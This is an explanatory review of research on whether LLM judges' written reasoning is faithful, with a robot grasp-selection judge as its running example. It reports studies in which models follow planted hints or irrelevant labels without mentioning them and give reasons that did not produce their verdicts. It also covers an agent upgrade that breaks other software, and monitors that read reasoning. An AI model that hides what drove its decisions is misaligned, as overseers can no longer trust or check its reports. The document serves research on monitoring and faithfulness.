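Reasoning from another model can also make a judge too lenient. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of answers when it saw only the answers and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. A narration that argues for a plan could mislead a judge in the same way, so a narration that reports only what happens is safer.

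### Extra computation or useful content

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict does more computation. The text also stores intermediate results that the model can use later. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that this storage is the real role of written reasoning, and that people shouldn't read the text as an explanation. If so, written reasoning could improve a verdict even when the ordinary meaning of its words contributes little.

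Researchers can test this by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler can improve a model's answers. The benefit depended on the kind of filler, and the best kind differed between models. Filler also changes the positions of words and what the model attends to, so the paper doesn't attribute the improvement to extra computation alone. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) adds evidence that models can do useful work during filler. When a model had to recall two numbers and add them, researchers could often read both numbers from its internal states at the filler tokens.

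Those experiments tested models answering questions, not judging answers. Jayarao and colleagues provide a rough substitute for a filler test, because they also tried other ways of spending computation on the same judge. These are the averages for the model with 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One immediate verdict | 1× | 79.1% |
| Several immediate verdicts combined | 3× | 80.0% |
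| Seven worked examples in the prompt | about 8× | 83.6% |
| Written reasoning | about 1.8× | 89.7% |

The amount of computation doesn't explain the gain by itself. But the comparison doesn't show that the reasoning's meaning was responsible, because separate verdicts can't build on one another, whereas computation during filler text can build on earlier steps. A better test would give the judge filler text as long as the reasoning in one condition, and reasoning about a different pair of answers in another.

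### How judging an outcome differs from judging an answer

SAGE's hard set is a reasonable stand-in for a robot's choice between plans, because six answers from one model tend to be similar, as do six grasps from one policy. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, failed the swap test on 25% of the hard pairs, compared with 7% of the easy ones.

Feng and colleagues had judges write criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which reduced failures on the swap test by 16%. A robot's judge could easily do the same by turning "serve the guest" into fixed criteria, such as keeping the inside of the cup clean, before reading any narrations. This would take less computation than reasoning afresh about each plan and would keep the criteria the same across comparisons.

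Judging a narrated outcome is less like judging maths or code, where written reasoning helps most. A written solution usually contains the steps a judge needs to check, but a narration may leave out a relevant fact, which reasoning can't supply. Reasoning is more likely to help the judge work out what a stated fact means for an unusual goal, such as why grasping the rim is better when the handle is oily. A judge that works from predicted images instead faces the kind of visual task on which written reasoning often lowers accuracy.

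*AJ-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the robot's situation because its judges use tools to check what an agent has done. GPT-5 mini generally did better with medium reasoning effort than with low, but high effort brought no consistent further gain. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking than without. The paper points out that reasoning well differs from choosing the right checks and interpreting their results.

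### Writing out the consequences first

Some systems tell the judge to write out the likely consequences of each action before deciding. *See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI shop assistant that watches a customer on video and decides whether to greet them, ask a question, give information, recommend something or do nothing. A 7-billion-parameter model describes the customer, predicts the effect of each of the five actions in words, and then chooses one.

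| Forecasts available to the model | Correct decisions out of 509 |
|---|---|
| All five actions | 63.7% |
| All except "do nothing" | 47.9% |
| None | 45.4% |

Withholding a single forecast removed most of the benefit. An option without a forecast may look worse than the others, so a judge that compares written forecasts should probably have one for every option.

The 18-point gain is hard to interpret, though. The researchers had trained the model to choose using forecasts, so removing them made its input unfamiliar. The training forecasts and the "correct" decisions also came from the same mostly synthetic set of rules about selling. A forecast could therefore help by providing clues to the rule behind the label, even if it was wrong about real customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, untrained on the task, scored 69.7% and 69.0%, so using a stronger model raised the score more than adding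 forecasts did.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses written predictions to stop computer-using agents from causing delayed harm. In the paper's example, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get one project running, which breaks other programs that need the old version. Before each action, a language model predicts in words the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any safety rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent has to propose a different action.

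The system scored above 97% for safety on two benchmarks and completed up to 21.4% more of its tasks than agents with guardrails that check only the present situation. But it also gives the agent advice and revises its plan after a rejection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the consequences. To measure that effect, researchers would need to have the same guardrail, with the same rules, approve or reject each action with and without the written forecast.

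## Whether the verdict rests on the written reasoning

A judge can describe a predicted outcome truthfully and give a sensible reason for its verdict, but still have reached the verdict some other way. It may have settled on an answer before it wrote anything, or relied on something it doesn't mention. If so, changing the description, even to correct a mistake, would not change the verdict.

### Two judges and one sentence

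Suppose judges A and B look at predicted images of the six cup grasps and choose plan 2. Both write, "Plan 2 takes the cup by the handle, so the inside stays clean," which is true of the plan. Judge A chose the plan for that reason, but judge B chose it because a label in its input marked plan 2 as recommended.

A researcher changes the sentence to "Plan 2 takes the cup by the rim, so the fingers touch the inside" and has each judge give its verdict again from that point. Judge A switches to plan 5, which also uses the handle, while judge B stays with plan 2. The original sentence was true in both cases, so comparing it with the images could not have revealed this difference between the judges.

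The edit provides stronger evidence when it shows that the text matters than when it suggests that it doesn't, because judge A would also have stayed with plan 2 if it had looked at the images again and noticed the mistake.

### What the tests can prove

Researchers developed most of these tests on language models that answer questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. Models often followed the suggestion without mentioning it in their chain of thought. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, put mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks. Later studies mostly apply the same few ideas to newer models.

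| Test | What the researcher does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a suggested answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it | The reasoning omits something that changed the answer | Whether the written steps also mattered |
| Early answering | Stops the reasoning partway and asks for an answer | The remaining text did not change the answer | Whether the model needed the text it had already written |
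| Deleting or corrupting steps | Removes a step or puts a mistake in it | The answer depends on that step | Whether an unchanged answer means the model ignored the step or repaired it |
| Predicting altered cases | Shows a reader the reasoning and asks how the model would answer a changed question | The reasoning helps the reader predict the model | Whether the model reached its answer that way |

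Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on ordinary questions, for example by asking whether A is less than B and then whether B is greater than A.

### How often models mention a hint

In the best-known experiment, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to that answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash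 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates were not clearly higher for larger models.

Young also used a more lenient classifier, which first searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. In a related paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), he searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords. The last column below gives the share of cases in which only the reasoning contained a keyword.

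| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, lenient classifier | Keyword only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% | 38.7% |
| Data attached to the question gives the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% | 56.2% |
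| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% | 62.7% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate when Sonnet classifies the transcripts and the highest under the lenient classifier. Models usually mention the professor, but it is often debatable whether their reasoning depends on the professor's opinion. The same transcripts could therefore support either the claim that models conceal their deference to experts or the claim that they admit it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports an overall rate of 74.4% for a third method, which uses only keywords and phrases.

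Across all the hints, only the reasoning contained a keyword in 55.4% of cases, both the reasoning and the final answer did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained one 93% of the time, and its answers never did. These figures probably overstate how often models knowingly leave the hint out, because the keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. Still, someone who reads only the verdict will miss many of the influences that appear in the reasoning.

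DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, almost twice the 2025 rate. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge used a broader definition. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication run with an automated research system at Redwood Research, used the original hints and couldn't reproduce the DeepSeek figures either. The rate was close to the 2025 one when Claude 3 Opus judged the transcripts, but much higher when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts.

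The replication covered thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All of the newer Anthropic models it tested followed some hints, although Anthropic had written that they used hints too rarely for the test to work. Every model was more likely to acknowledge a hint that had led it to a wrong answer than one that had led it to a right answer. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers dropped questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. If the same holds for judges, they will be least likely to acknowledge shortcuts that usually work, which accuracy tests are also least likely to expose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left the hints out.

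### Judges that follow labels

*The Silent Judge* (2025) also planted hints for AI judges, attaching irrelevant labels to the two answers they compared. The judges favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and answers labelled as human over those labelled as coming from a language model. They never gave the label as a reason in their justifications.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a more mixed pattern. Labels giving the author's age changed many verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned them. Some judges did mention labels giving the author's ethnicity, even though these had little consistent effect on verdicts.

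In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older method, with the source labels correct, swapped or hidden. They measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same, because an explanation that changes with the label while the verdict doesn't probably didn't produce the verdict. In their remedy, the judge writes notes on each summary with quotations from the document, cannot change the notes later, and scores the summaries from the notes alone. This made judges much less sensitive to the labels. A label that is visible while the judge writes its notes could still bias them, so it is safer to hide the label until the notes are finished.

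### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses leaving something out with misreporting it. A model does many calculations in parallel, and no short text could list them all. Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints and examined reasoning that failed to mention them. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the reasoning they could examine passed another test, which reasoning passes if training the model to forget a single step changes its answer. This test is lenient, because one influential step is enough to pass.

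The researchers also separated two effects of a hint on the probability of the suggested answer: a direct effect and an indirect effect through the judge's written reasoning. Suppose a judge gives plan 2 a 30% probability. The researchers add a label recommending plan 2 but keep the judge's original reasoning. If the probability rises to 40%, the direct effect is 10 points. They then remove the label and insert the reasoning the judge wrote while the label was there. If the probability is now 55%, the indirect effect is 25 points, measured from the original 30%.

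With a hint from a professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint changed the reasons the model wrote, and those reasons changed the answer but didn't fully explain it. An editing test would show that the answer depended on the text, but not what had slanted it.

Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor reached about 90%, and they take this as a sign that the attempts without a mention were merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would also reach about 90% in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.9), and a user normally sees only one. For hints in the question's attached data or in visual marks, more attempts made little difference.

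METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asks whether a model's written reasoning contains enough to reveal what the model did. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025), models received maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required doing a calculation or solving a puzzle. A model might write that a number came to it in a dream, then openly do the clue's arithmetic. METR counts such reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense, because it shows the steps even though it misreports where the number came from.

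When a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate model read the reasoning without being told whether there had been a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which the first model used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it did not. It did almost as well on simple clues that models often did not mention.

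These results are strong, although METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues reliably. The detector would also raise many false alarms where the behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct. How much the results reassure us about a robot's judge depends on how hard the judge's decision is. Preferring a handle grasp for a guest is probably easy enough for a model to do without writing anything, so METR's result is little help in telling whether the model's stated reason is the real one.

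A judge that reads only the reasoning may also detect unfaithfulness poorly. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how a model's internal states change as it writes. On five sets of labelled examples from a Qwen3 model, the classifier averaged 74.9%, where guessing scores 50%. A language model reading the text averaged 57.5%, and early answering averaged 60.7%. METR's detector had an easier task, because it only had to recognise that a clue had been used somewhere.

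### When the reasoning constrains the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model follows a mistake in its own reasoning. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google:

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
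|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school maths, the model usually reached the right answer without commenting on the mistake, so it evidently didn't need the corrupted step. On harder questions, it followed the mistake more often. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model but was weaker in a model trained to reason, which followed fewer mistakes of any kind.

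The maths mistakes were wrong numbers or operations and the others were misleading sentences, so Jia and Mu also tried both kinds on maths. Wrong numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases on a difficult arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate for school maths. Jia and Mu attribute almost all the explained variation to difficulty, but misleading sentences carried through in at most 24.2% of cases on the same task, so the kind of mistake must matter too. In one sample of difficult cases classed as following the corrupted step, human reviewers disagreed with 40% of the classifications, which suggests that the reported rate for difficult reasoning is too high.

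This result agrees in direction with METR's, in that the text is more likely to matter when the model can't easily manage without it. Jia and Mu point out that this creates a dilemma for anyone who monitors reasoning, because the text is least informative about easy decisions, and on hard ones a mistake may already have affected the answer by the time someone reads it.

Even when the reasoning as a whole matters, readers can't easily tell which steps do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by having a model finish the problem 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The importance is the change in how often it reaches its original answer:

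importance = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of point A. Only the second remark had an effect, although the two look equally useful. It led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but well below the limit set by measurement noise. Training helped them with reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but only a little with reasoning that ended in a right one.

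A step can have a low score and still be useful, because removing one version changes nothing if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. For the same reason, Du and colleagues overstate their case when they describe some problems as effectively solved before the response begins. They measured success by letting the model reason from the first step onwards, so the model may have needed to reason even though it didn't need any particular version of the reasoning.

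A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), researchers repeatedly pressed Qwen3-32B to abandon correct answers. When it first gave in, its reasoning had still concluded that the correct answer was right about half the time. A robot's designer should therefore check that the judge selected the plan its reasoning supports.

### Training models to give faithful reasons

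In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) turn the prediction test into a training method. A model answers a question that contains a hint, and a second model reads its reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the hint's influence clear. Training then makes the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely. This discourages the model from leaving hints out of its reasoning or claiming an influence they did not have, but it doesn't discourage the model from using them.

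They scored the method by how well the second model could detect a hint's influence:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of other answers cleared)

A detector that never flagged an influence would score 0, however rare the influence was. Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 35 points. But training improved predictions by only 2 points on more general changes to the question, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral one. The gains also did not extend to hints that argue against an answer. The model seems to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence. Zaman and Srivastava had warned that training might teach models to mention hints instead of the factors behind their decisions.

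Two other methods reward the quality of the text more directly. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model using a critic that checks whether its reasoning matches what it sees and whether each step follows from the last. The trained robot responded to rare changes in the scene 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains judges to write reasons from which their verdicts logically follow. Both methods could still produce idle text like judge B's sentence about the handle, which was accurate and logically supported its choice. The robot's better response to changes is stronger evidence that it relies on its reasoning than a high score from the critic would be.

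### Editing what a judge reads

A narration is written before the verdict, usually by another model, so the judge can't have invented it afterwards as a justification. But the judge may still ignore it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge evaluated pairs of responses, one written to meet a stated criterion and the other to violate it. Its verdict should have reversed between the two, but did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, so the judge's true rate is probably higher.

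In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) changed a model's written reasons to see whether its verdicts would change. The model, LLaDA-8B, can fill in missing words in any order. It judged whether evidence supported each of 500 factual claims, and was normally right 86% to 89% of the time. Devasier then forced it to justify the wrong verdict, hid words such as "true" and "false", and had it judge the claim again with that justification in place. Accuracy fell to 57.3% with these justifications and rose to 97.1% with ones written by people.

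The verdict clearly depended on the supplied text. But when LLaDA generated its own text, its verdict stabilized within the first few steps, before the justification was complete. An editing test shows that text can change a verdict, though this doesn't prove that the original text produced the original verdict.

Two studies of DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes its reasoning before it moves, reached opposite conclusions about whether that reasoning affects its actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave the model an instruction that named the wrong object, then inserted the reasoning it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), reversing what the reasoning said about closing the gripper barely changed the arm's movement and had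 less effect than inserting gibberish. Most likely, the inserted text had little effect unless it was the robot's only correct source for the goal.

For a judge of narrated outcomes, a single edit wouldn't be enough. A useful test would compare several:

| Edit | What a judge that relies on the stated facts should do |
|---|---|
| Exchange "handle" and "rim" between two otherwise similar narrations | Switch to the plan that now mentions the handle |
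| Reword a narration without changing its facts | Keep its verdict |
| Change the colour of the cup | Keep its verdict |
| List the plans in a different order | Choose the same plan |

If swapping the grasps changes 70% of verdicts and rewording changes 15%, the facts account for roughly 55 points and the rest may be sensitivity to wording. Researchers should count only switches to the right plan, since a confusing edit could make a judge choose another plan at random. They should also keep the text about the same length. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that a convincing test of written reasoning must change its meaning while keeping the amount of computation fixed.

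A narration may state the deciding fact twice, for instance by mentioning both the handle and the clean inside of the cup. Changing only one mention might leave the verdict the same even if the judge relies on the narration, so the edit should change every statement that depends on the grasp. If the judge also sees the predicted images, researchers need to change the words and the images separately to find out which affects the verdict. If the judge writes its own reasoning, they should edit that separately too, because the verdict can depend on the narration without depending on the judge's explanation.

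Nobody appears to have published such a test for a judge of narrated outcomes. FOREWARN's results do indicate that its judge's choices depended on the narrations overall, because the judge had no other information about how the plans differed and still chose far better than the policy alone. The results don't show which words the judge used, or whether it used them in any particular trial. Researchers could find out without a robot by editing the existing narrations and rerunning only the judge.
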